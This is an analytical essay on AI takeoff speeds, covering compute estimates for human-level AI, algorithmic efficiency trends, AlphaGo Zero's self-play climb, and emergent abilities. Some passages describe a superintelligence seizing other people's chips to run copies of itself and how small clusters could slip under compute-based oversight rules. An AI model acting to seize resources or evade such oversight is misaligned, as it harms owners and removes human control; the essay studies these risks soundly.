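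Byrnes regards 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what the 4090 can do, as a very conservative upper limit on the computing power needed. Other estimates are both higher and lower. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ for a system with human parity five years after the first such system. Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got general intelligence running on a home computer from 1995. He thinks a superintelligence could probably get it running on a 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts the 286 would be enough, because it can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person knows.

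Byrnes gave 75 percent odds that one gaming PC from January 2023 could run the AI about three years after the method becomes widely known, by which time programmers would have made it much more efficient. The first version could need far more computing power. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects early versions to use about 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime, so someone with a huge cluster would have a powerful system more than a year before anyone could train one on a gaming card. Byrnes replies that most experiments happen on small machines, and that a university group with a new method would probably try to reach human level with whatever hardware it had.

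There are precedents for both small and large amounts of computing power. The network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 trained for about a week on two gaming graphics cards. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, used 5,000 specialised chips.

Byrnes again uses people as a guide to estimate how much more computation it takes to train a mind than to run one. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, those twenty years come to 6 × 10²² FLOP, three times his training budget. For AI systems, the writer Holden Karnofsky put the ratio of training to a year of running at several hundred million, apparently by extrapolating from language models. Byrnes says he has no good explanation for the difference. One suggestion is that a brain of human size would ideally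 learn for millions of years, but human lives are too short. If so, the twenty years reflect the limits of a human life, and a machine with the same design would keep improving with much more training.

### Cannell's objection

Cannell thinks this hardware is much too weak. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues that evolution has been improving neural networks for half a billion years and that brains are now close to the point where any improvement in one respect makes them worse in another. A design suddenly thousands of times better would have to be very unlike anything evolution or AI researchers have tried.

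Part of this dispute is about energy efficiency. Yudkowsky wrote that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell calculates that if the brain does 10¹⁴ operations a second on 10 watts, a millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he considers too little for any ordinary kind of circuit to work reliably. He may well be right, but a machine doesn't have to be energy-efficient to be small. Byrnes points out that a chip using a thousand times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour in electricity.

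Moving data is the more serious problem. In the brain, each synapse both stores information and calculates, but a graphics card must fetch its numbers from separate memory. If each of 10¹⁴ operations a second needs its own byte, the card must fetch 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and a 4090 can fetch only 10¹². At that rate, running the brain's method would take a hundred cards. A card also reaches its advertised speed by multiplying large, full grids of numbers, whereas a grid of brain connections would be nearly all zeros because most neurons aren't connected to most others.

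Byrnes replies that the brain holds much less information than estimates based on its synapses imply. He guesses that the language model GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes, and that it holds a hundred times as much information about subjects such as grammar, celebrity gossip and entomology as any person does. A person's knowledge of these subjects would then take up about one gigabyte. The areas that store it make up around a tenth of the cortex, so he estimates that the whole cortex holds 10 gigabytes or less. To accumulate 10 gigabytes, a person would have to permanently store 100 bits every second for 25 years. A 4090 graphics card could read all of it a hundred times a second.

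In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind of that size would not fit on it all at once. Byrnes left his odds unchanged. He thinks most memories are dormant until something prompts them, as when someone needs several hints from a friend to recall an old drawing. A machine could perhaps keep such memories on a slower disk. That is plausible, but it leaves a single card with less memory to spare than in his original calculation.

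Cannell also argues that compact storage requires extra computation, so the brain may use its many synapses to reduce the computation it has to do. Byrnes tested this by comparing the cortex with GPT-3. By his figures, one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, while a tenth of the cortex does ten times as many in a third of a second. If the two produce about the same amount of thinking, the brain isn't saving computation. But nobody knows whether they do, and GPT-3 couldn't do most of what people do with that part of the brain. Cannell's objection can't be settled until someone knows what the cortex computes, or at least builds something that does the same job.

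Cannell multiplies 10¹⁴ operations a second by 32 years to get 10²³ operations for training a brain, or 10²⁵ if he counts operations wasted on zeros. After allowing for slow memory, he estimates that training a human-level system on graphics chips would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Training | FLOP | Time on ten H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's budget | 2 × 10²² | 23 days |
| Twenty years of a brain at 10¹⁴ operations a second | 6 × 10²² | 10 weeks |
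| Cannell's low estimate for human level | 10²⁴ | 3 years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 63 years |
| Cannell's high estimate for human level | 10²⁶ | 320 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 years |

Cannell's high estimate requires a large data centre, but his low one requires only about 280,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost a little over half a million dollars, which many small companies could afford. So even if he is right that the brain is hard to beat, a superhuman system might need only fairly modest hardware.

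All these figures are for one mind at about human level. The superintelligence that Byrnes describes is more like a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. Even without the speed-up, running them on one 4090 each would take a million cards and about 450 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. In early 2023 Byrnes had heard that Nvidia had sold 130,000 of the cards. The hardware in a basement might be enough to train the system, but to run a million copies of itself it would have to take over a very large number of chips belonging to other people.

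### Whether ordinary progress will get there

Language models need less training compute every year to reach the same scores, so the hardware claim might come true gradually, without a new method. Epoch AI's study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. A thousandfold reduction would take a little over six years at that rate, or three years at tenfold a year.

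More recent estimates are mostly higher and don't agree well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls two- to sixfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers a fall of about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also from Epoch AI, compares models of similar ability and finds falls of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable. An Epoch AI researcher gives a best guess of tenfold in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, and adds that his guess could easily change.

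MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the fastest estimate of how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. It divides a public index that averages ten tests into levels. For each level, it draws a line over time through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold on an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data. After allowing for other evidence, the paper estimates a 20-fold fall per year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

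The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes a spot check in which Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But when the author kept only the compute figures in which Epoch AI had most confidence, the rates for different levels ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year. A commenter objected that results this scattered made the method unreliable. The author agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but said that most of the results were still well above threefold a year.

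The compute needed to reach the level that GPT-4 only just reached at its March 2023 release fell 8.6-fold a year. If that trend continued, somebody could match GPT-4's scores with a thousandth of its compute by about the middle of 2026, so 2 × 10²² FLOP isn't an absurdly small budget for a system like GPT-4. Byrnes's claim is much stronger, because he expects the same budget to produce something as capable as a person.

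Catching up also takes less computing power than going first, because developers can use distillation, as DeepSeek did when it trained its small model on R1's worked examples. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train, though the original had to be trained first. The first superhuman system would have no superhuman model to copy, so these rates are better evidence of how fast the ability would spread than of how little computing power it would take to create.

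Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the causes of the long-run trend, a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much worse the models became. Everything they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other research that the improvements they hadn't tested would add less than another tenfold gain.

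Most of the remaining gain came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain would be more than 20,000-fold. Epoch AI points out that this is a very long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short.

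Dependence on scale is more of a problem for the search than for Byrnes's budget. On the same extrapolation, a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP would still get about half the gain of one at 10²³. But a researcher who tests ideas in very small runs may not notice which of them would be a thousand times better in a large one.

Byrnes draws on this work in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, have increased computing efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes the rest of the gains to better data, ways of handling longer texts, and engineering work that must eventually reach a limit because a chip can't run above its full capacity.

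As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small chatbot by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, while GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to show that his account is possible, and says he has never trained a language model. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that he leaves out the training that follows the first stage, such as rewarding a model for correct answers. The commenter says this training lets a small model match a much larger one that hasn't had it.

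If Byrnes is right about the past, ordinary improvement in learning methods is far too slow to put a human-level AI on a gaming card soon, so his estimate depends entirely on a new method. The transformer is his best precedent because, if the extrapolation holds, it shows that a single design change can cut the computing power needed for a large training run by a factor of thousands.

### Very small reasoning models

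In 2025 two tiny networks did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million weights. The largest Llama 3.1 has about 15,000 times as many. One part of the model updates quickly and another slowly, which its designers compared to different rhythms in the brain. It trained on about a thousand puzzles and no text, and Sapient reported a score of 40 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 32 percent on puzzles it keeps private and 2 percent on the harder second version.

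The foundation then changed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five percentage points of it, so the brain-like design contributed little to the score. Much more came from a loop in which the network produces an answer, takes that answer as input and revises it. The makers had also trained the network on rotated and recoloured copies of the example grids from the test puzzles, though without the answers. When the foundation trained it on those examples alone, it scored 31 percent, compared with 41 percent in the same set-up with all the puzzles included. The network had evidently learned mostly about those particular puzzles, and less about how to solve puzzles in general.

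Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified the design further. Her Tiny Recursive Model has one network with two layers and 7 million weights, and it trained for about three days on four H100s. She reported scores of 45 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8 percent on the second, while the foundation measured 40 and 6 percent. The model solved 87 percent of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles with two layers but about 80 percent with four, probably because a larger network memorises a small training set too easily. Both systems give every puzzle an identifying label that the network learns during training, so neither can attempt a new puzzle without more training.

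These results are good for such small networks, and they support the idea that repeated revision can make up for size, at least on puzzles. But the Sudoku solver and the ARC solver are separately trained networks, and neither can process language. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 98 percent on the first version of ARC for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents a puzzle. That model is vastly larger, and it can also write software and answer questions about history.

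Small programs have long beaten people at single tasks. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes quotes Paul Christiano's remark that superhuman chess takes a much smaller brain than an insect's. Byrnes roughly estimates that a network of under 50 million weights is probably enough, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano also thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, would easily outdo human scientists.

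Cannell draws the opposite lesson in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. A few simple rules describe everything that can happen on a Go board, so a small network can learn everything about the game, and most of a human brain's capacity goes unused when playing it. AlphaZero also needed far more practice games than any person could play in a lifetime. ARC puzzles are more varied than Go, but they are still small grids with short rules. If someone could build Christiano's crow and it did science, it would be much better evidence than any puzzle solver that modest hardware is enough.

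### What rules about data centres would miss

Current rules identify risky AI partly by the size of the training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶. The EU limit is 500 times Byrnes's budget, and California's is 5,000 times. Even for language models, a fixed limit becomes less effective over time. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today will take 10²² in three years.

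This is the main reason Byrnes expects so little from regulation. He thinks the dangerous research is done by people who experiment with toy models and publish the results online, and that a ban on this is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He mentions that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway before a court found the restrictions unconstitutional. He also worries that campaigns against large language models help the researchers who are trying to replace those models, because these researchers can say they don't like language models either.

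He also argues that it wouldn't help much if training did turn out to need a big data centre. Somebody would eventually leak the trained weights, and adapting an existing system takes far less compute than training one.

MIRI's technical governance team tried to deal with small systems in a draft international agreement published in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and let inspectors monitor it. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, including methods for consumer hardware.

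Byrnes's training run would fall just inside the range the agreement supervises, but his ten H100s would be below the limit for registration. Sixteen H100s running at full speed could complete 2 × 10²² operations in 15 days without any inspector knowing where they were. To stop a system like his, the agreement would therefore depend on its restrictions on research, which are much harder to check than a data centre, where inspectors can measure electricity use.

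For language models, limits on chips look more useful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts the findings about scale as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless governments also limit compute. As long as training runs keep growing, developers keep getting larger gains from methods they already have. Chip limits would slow both the growth of training runs and the gains that come with it.

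How well MIRI's draft would work depends heavily on whose estimate is right. If training a human-level system takes 10²⁶ FLOP, as in Cannell's higher estimate, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about 200 years to train one. At his lower estimate, it would need two years.

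## Whether ability can jump without self-improvement

The third part of the claim is that a system would go from mediocre to superhuman in days, or about two years at most. Even a system that fits in a basement might instead take decades, with many people watching. I. J. Good expected an explosion because the machine would design its own successors. Byrnes thinks the rise would be sharp even if human researchers did all the work, so his argument doesn't depend on how good machines become at AI research.

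### The last piece

Some designs do almost nothing until every essential part is in place, and then they do a great deal. Suppose engineers copy a modern steam engine one piece at a time. A boiler with no piston only boils water, and the copy probably won't turn a wheel until the last piece goes in. If a general learning method is like that, researchers could work on it for years and produce only toy demonstrations, and then one more part could make it remarkably capable.

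One objection to a sudden jump in ability comes from evolution. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps fairly soon, so the brain must consist of innovations that were each useful when they appeared, and half of its design should be useful too. But researchers don't have to discover the parts in the order in which they evolved. Steam engines improved step by step from crude but useful early models, yet a copy of a late model can still fail because it lacks one valve. Something can also be useful to an animal without impressing people who work in AI. A program as clever as a rat would look poor next to a chatbot, even if it already contained every important idea and only needed to be bigger.

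A threshold explains why ability might appear suddenly, but not why it would be superhuman at that point. Adding the last piece to a steam engine makes it run, but doesn't make it better than every other engine. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to expect that a system that reaches human ability will go well past it.

### Thirty person-years

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes thinks that once the new method first looks relevant to general intelligence, reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper limit for calendar time. At the low end, a single training run would pass through both stages, perhaps within the same week.

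Byrnes's main reason is that the new method would not imitate people. A language model learns to continue human text, so it gains a lot of human ability early on, but Byrnes expects it to stop improving once it reaches what people already know. People don't just start repeating the baffling things they hear. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one, as they did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar would not. A system that learned like these children couldn't get human understanding by imitation, so it would have to work out an enormous amount itself before it could do any intellectual job that language models can't. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would stop it after that point but not before.

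His estimate is less startling than it first appears because it leaves out the work needed to make the method relevant, which he thinks is most of the work. The starting point also shifts as language models improve, because a new method then has to do more before anyone notices it, leaving a smaller gap between that level and superintelligence. The claim could therefore come true partly because new methods had to be more capable to get noticed.

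Byrnes sees many ways to improve a system once it reaches human level. Its owners could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and merge what the copies learn. Critics reply that developers could do most of this earlier, to make up for the faults of an immature design. A rather dim system might be valuable if it ran a thousand times faster than a person, in which case the world would see useful weak versions first. Byrnes answers that a gradual rise requires a bottleneck, something that lets the system do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one, but that is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because nobody knows how the method works, and people rarely know what will be hard about a machine before they have built one.

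He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to explain how he differs from others who expect a fast rise:

$$\text{rate of change of intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Forecasters who expect language models to take off quickly think that recalcitrance is high and increasing, but that automated AI researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low after the change of method, so the same effort as before would be enough for a fast takeoff.

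The system he expects at the end of the two years would not know everything. If its training had never mentioned cryptocurrency, it might not be able to answer questions about it. But after a day of reading and trying out the code, which at its speed would be months or years of study, it would understand cryptocurrency better than any human expert. The developers could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would gain them months at best, since going slowly would require excellent secrecy and a group far enough ahead to give up some of its lead.

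### AlphaGo Zero

Byrnes compares the new method to DeepMind's AlphaZero. He writes that getting such a program from nothing to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it from there to strongly superhuman takes very little. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, is the best-documented case of a system that went from random play to superhuman strength without human examples.

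*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. A neural network takes in the board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random weights, so its play is random at first. Before each move, a search procedure looks ahead 1,600 times, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each time, it follows a line of play to a position it hasn't examined yet and gets the network's estimate for it. It mostly explores moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, but it also tries some it has neglected. The moves it examines most are usually better than the network's first choices.

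The program plays whole games against itself in this way. Training then changes the network's weights so that it predicts the winner more accurately and its first choices look more like those of the search. The improved network makes the next search better, which produces better games to learn from. Even random games are informative at first, because the rules determine who won. Each training step tries to reduce a single quantity:

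$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's prediction of that result, *π* is the set of move probabilities from the search, and *p* is the set from the network. The last term discourages large weights *θ*, and the constant *c* sets how strongly.

The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After three hours the program was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had trained for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It discovered many standard human corner sequences and later chose new variations over them. It was slow to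 learn ladders, a capturing pattern that people learn in their first lessons.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The ratings below come from the tournament that followed. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75 percent of the time.

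| Program | First known for | Human games in training | Chips used in play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating the European champion, October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beating top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Learning from scratch, October 2017 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

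TPUs are Google's own AI chips. The four in the last row would fit in a basement, but they only ran the trained AlphaGo Zero, and training took far more. If a game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move would take about 12 years to play one after another. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run about 1,500 games at once.

There was no jump inside the training run either. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round of the loop improved the program by a small amount, and the learning curve was smooth. The climb looked like a jump from outside because it took only three days. A good part of the improvement on earlier versions also came from a better design. When DeepMind compared networks trained on the same games, a newer type of network added more than 600 rating points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

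AlphaZero followed in December 2017. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes it as a program that, given the rules of any two-player strategy game and "copious hardware", trains a network to play almost perfectly. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. It learned each game separately, so the version that played chess couldn't play Go.

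### What one board game can show

Yudkowsky thought these results favoured his side of the old debate. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017), he pointed out that the program had improved when DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge. He felt this supported his earlier claim that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". He also noted that one laboratory had pulled ahead of everyone else with a simple system, without a market of specialised companies to supply the components.

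Yudkowsky was most struck by the speed of progress in computer Go. Within two years, programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that people stopped competing against them. In the debate with Hanson, he had argued mainly from self-improvement, but Go suggested that improving and simplifying a design could produce something like foom without self-improvement. He admitted that he hadn't predicted this and had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

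Hanson replied that the question was whether a small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, not whether a program could improve quickly at one task. He noted that computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people, such as methods for sorting lists and for fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero added one more, and he saw no reason to think it was close to the last one needed. Most practical software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually harder than finding the right tools. Hanson thought the best evidence would be how complex broadly capable systems turn out to be. He agreed that neither view was easy to prove wrong.

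Hanson's argument about generality is more convincing than Yudkowsky's. Go has exact rules, both players can see everything, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the physical world. A system learning to run a company would get very few complete tries. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and argued that people needed centuries to learn Go, even though it was also a closed system with perfect feedback for them. He is right that people learn slowly, but that doesn't show how quickly a machine would learn where feedback is scarce.

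On complexity, though, AlphaGo Zero was stronger evidence than Hanson allowed. Earlier Go programs used hand-made features and separate parts, and AlphaGo Zero played better without them. It would matter if this recurred in broader systems, and to some extent it has. In a later comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, observed that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which beat all sorts of specialised programs with a simple, standard design and a great deal of computing power. By Hanson's own standard, these models are better evidence than AlphaGo Zero because they are broad.

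DeepMind's lead didn't last long either. In May 2018 Facebook released an open-source program of superhuman strength, which it had trained with the published method on 2,000 graphics chips. The method was short and easy to copy for anyone who had the hardware. This makes it harder to argue that a single project would stay ahead of everyone else, or that someone could build such a system in a basement.

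### A worse version comes first

Paul Christiano gave the main argument for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse general intelligence before anyone builds a very good one. That version would still be valuable enough to transform the economy, so the first superintelligence would appear in a world that weaker AI had already changed.

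Christiano made a testable prediction, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than today. Byrnes expects no such growth before superintelligence. Christiano is less sure than the label "gradualist" suggests, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

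He answers the chimpanzee comparison, which seems to count against him, by arguing that evolution did not select apes for skill with technology, whereas companies try hard to make AI useful at every stage. His argument is weaker when nobody can tell that a method is an early version of a better one. If the unfinished method solves only toy problems, investors have no reason to prefer it to the many other ideas that do the same.

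Gradual progress can also be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses a forecast in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to all of them in about three years, with no sudden jump. A government that needs five years to pass a law might be too slow to respond to either kind of progress.

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, applied Christiano's argument to Byrnes's. He expects inefficient early versions to work on a huge cluster more than a year before a gaming card would be enough. He wrote that those versions could already automate large parts of AI research, and that developers could get something useful sooner by combining one with a language model or training it partly on human examples.

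Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help, because a module that made a person automatically repeat what she had heard would probably interfere with her understanding. But existing systems such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero successfully combine human examples with trial and error. The new method may differ, but Byrnes needs a reason why it can't benefit from the same combination.

Byrnes also suggested that today's language models are like the older Go programs and the new method will be like AlphaGo. But Greenblatt pointed out that the older programs played quite well using human heuristics, and that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. If the comparison holds, language models will do a substantial share of human work before the new method overtakes them, so the world will look very different by then.

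Greenblatt has tried to measure how quickly systems pass through that range, using standard deviations (SD) of human skill within a profession. In a profession of two million people, someone 1 SD above average ranks roughly 300,000th, someone 3 SD above ranks about 2,700th, and 5 SD is slightly above the best. He estimates from AlphaGo Zero's learning curve that it gained perhaps 2 to 4 SD for each tenfold increase in compute. He also estimates that it went from the level of about the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of training.

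He expects less from other systems. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts the gain near top human level at about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase, with "huge error bars". Effective compute counts better methods as the extra computation that would give the same improvement. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.4 SD on several university entrance exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Three generations of OpenAI's reasoning models also improved by about 1 SD each in programming contests. *Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data* suggests a faster rate of about 3 SD per tenfold increase in training compute, with about two such increases covering the range from 3 SD below average human IQ to 3 SD above.

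These rates strongly affect how much warning people would get. The table shows what it would take to go from the middle of a profession to its best member, a distance of 5 SD. The last column assumes effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, Redwood Research's figure for recent progress.

| Gain per tenfold increase | Increase in effective compute for 5 SD | Time at 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
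| 1.2 SD | 15,000-fold | 3.5 years |
| 2 SD | 320-fold | 2.1 years |
| 4 SD | 18-fold | 1.1 years |

Even at AlphaGo's rate, the rise would take a year or two if the present pace continued. DeepMind covered the distance in days because it already had the hardware to keep training. Byrnes's scenario would have the same advantage if his estimate of training compute is right, because an existing cluster could then increase the compute for a small new system a thousandfold almost immediately. Greenblatt admits that returns near human level could be as high as 4 to 6 SD, and the rise might then take months or even weeks. He also says that AlphaGo Zero's rate might be closer to 1 SD without search during play. The network's rating falls from 5,185 to 3,055 when it chooses moves without searching.

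He gives a 3 percent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives a 10 percent chance of a jump worth two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate its own research. He counts the enormous investment in AI, which Yudkowsky's view didn't predict, as evidence for gradual progress, but only by about two to one. At that ratio, someone who was 90 percent sure of a sudden jump would still be about 82 percent sure.

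### Jumps in language models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected apparent cases of language models suddenly gaining an ability at a certain scale. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then the score rose sharply.

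Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten digits and gets credit only if all of them are correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 0.1 percent. At 80 percent per digit it will score 11 percent, and at 95 percent it will score 60 percent. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's jump in arithmetic became a smooth rise. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

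Jason Wei, first author of the 2022 paper, answered that people often want all-or-nothing scoring. If someone asks what 15 + 23 is, the answer should be 38, and 37 is no use. Wei is right that such scoring can reflect how useful a system is. A system that completes 95 percent of the steps in a long job may be worth very little, and its value can increase suddenly when its error rate gets low enough. But Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a researcher who measures the steps can see the change coming.

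Later work found that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) followed models of different sizes through training. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then they improved. This happened even when scores gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that briefly training smaller models on a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, the results could be used to predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times the compute.

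Language models offer a small example of a jump when the last piece is added. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic studied how these models learn to continue a pattern they have seen earlier in the same text. The mechanism needs two parts. The first marks each word with the word that came before it. The second then uses these marks to find where the current word appeared earlier, and copies what followed. Networks with only one layer can't form this mechanism. Networks with more layers form it within a short stretch of training, and their ability to use earlier text improves abruptly at the same time. So neural networks do have thresholds, but this one produced a useful skill that every sizeable model learns early in training, which is far from a jump in general ability.

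### Two records from 2026

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC test, consists of small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to explore to work out the goal, and the score depends partly on how few actions the player takes compared with people. Humans can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the highest score by a leading model was 0.5 percent at the test's release in March. The foundation measured scores of 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

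The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, shows no such leap. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Its page on the index's trend gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* did find an earlier acceleration, with the best score rising about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. But at 14 points a year, the trend alone would have added only about 7 points between March and September 2026.

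Both records can be right because a test score has a floor and a ceiling. While every game is too hard, a model can improve a lot without scoring any points. Once its ability gets near the difficulty of the games, a small improvement lets it score on many of them at once. Near the maximum score, few points are left to gain. Steady improvement in ability therefore produces an S-shaped curve of scores on any test whose problems are about equally hard.

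Converting the scores to odds removes much of this distortion. A score of 0.5 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 199, and 30.2 percent to about 1 to 2.3, so the odds rose 86-fold in four months, or roughly threefold a month. From July to September they rose to about 1.7 to 1, again close to threefold a month. Three results from different models can't establish a law, and the score isn't strictly a success rate, but the numbers look more like fast, steady progress than a single jump.

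An average over many tests is even smoother. At any time, scores are rising steeply on a few tests, while on others they are still near zero or almost at the maximum. As scores on one test level off, scores on another start to climb, so the average keeps rising at about the same rate.

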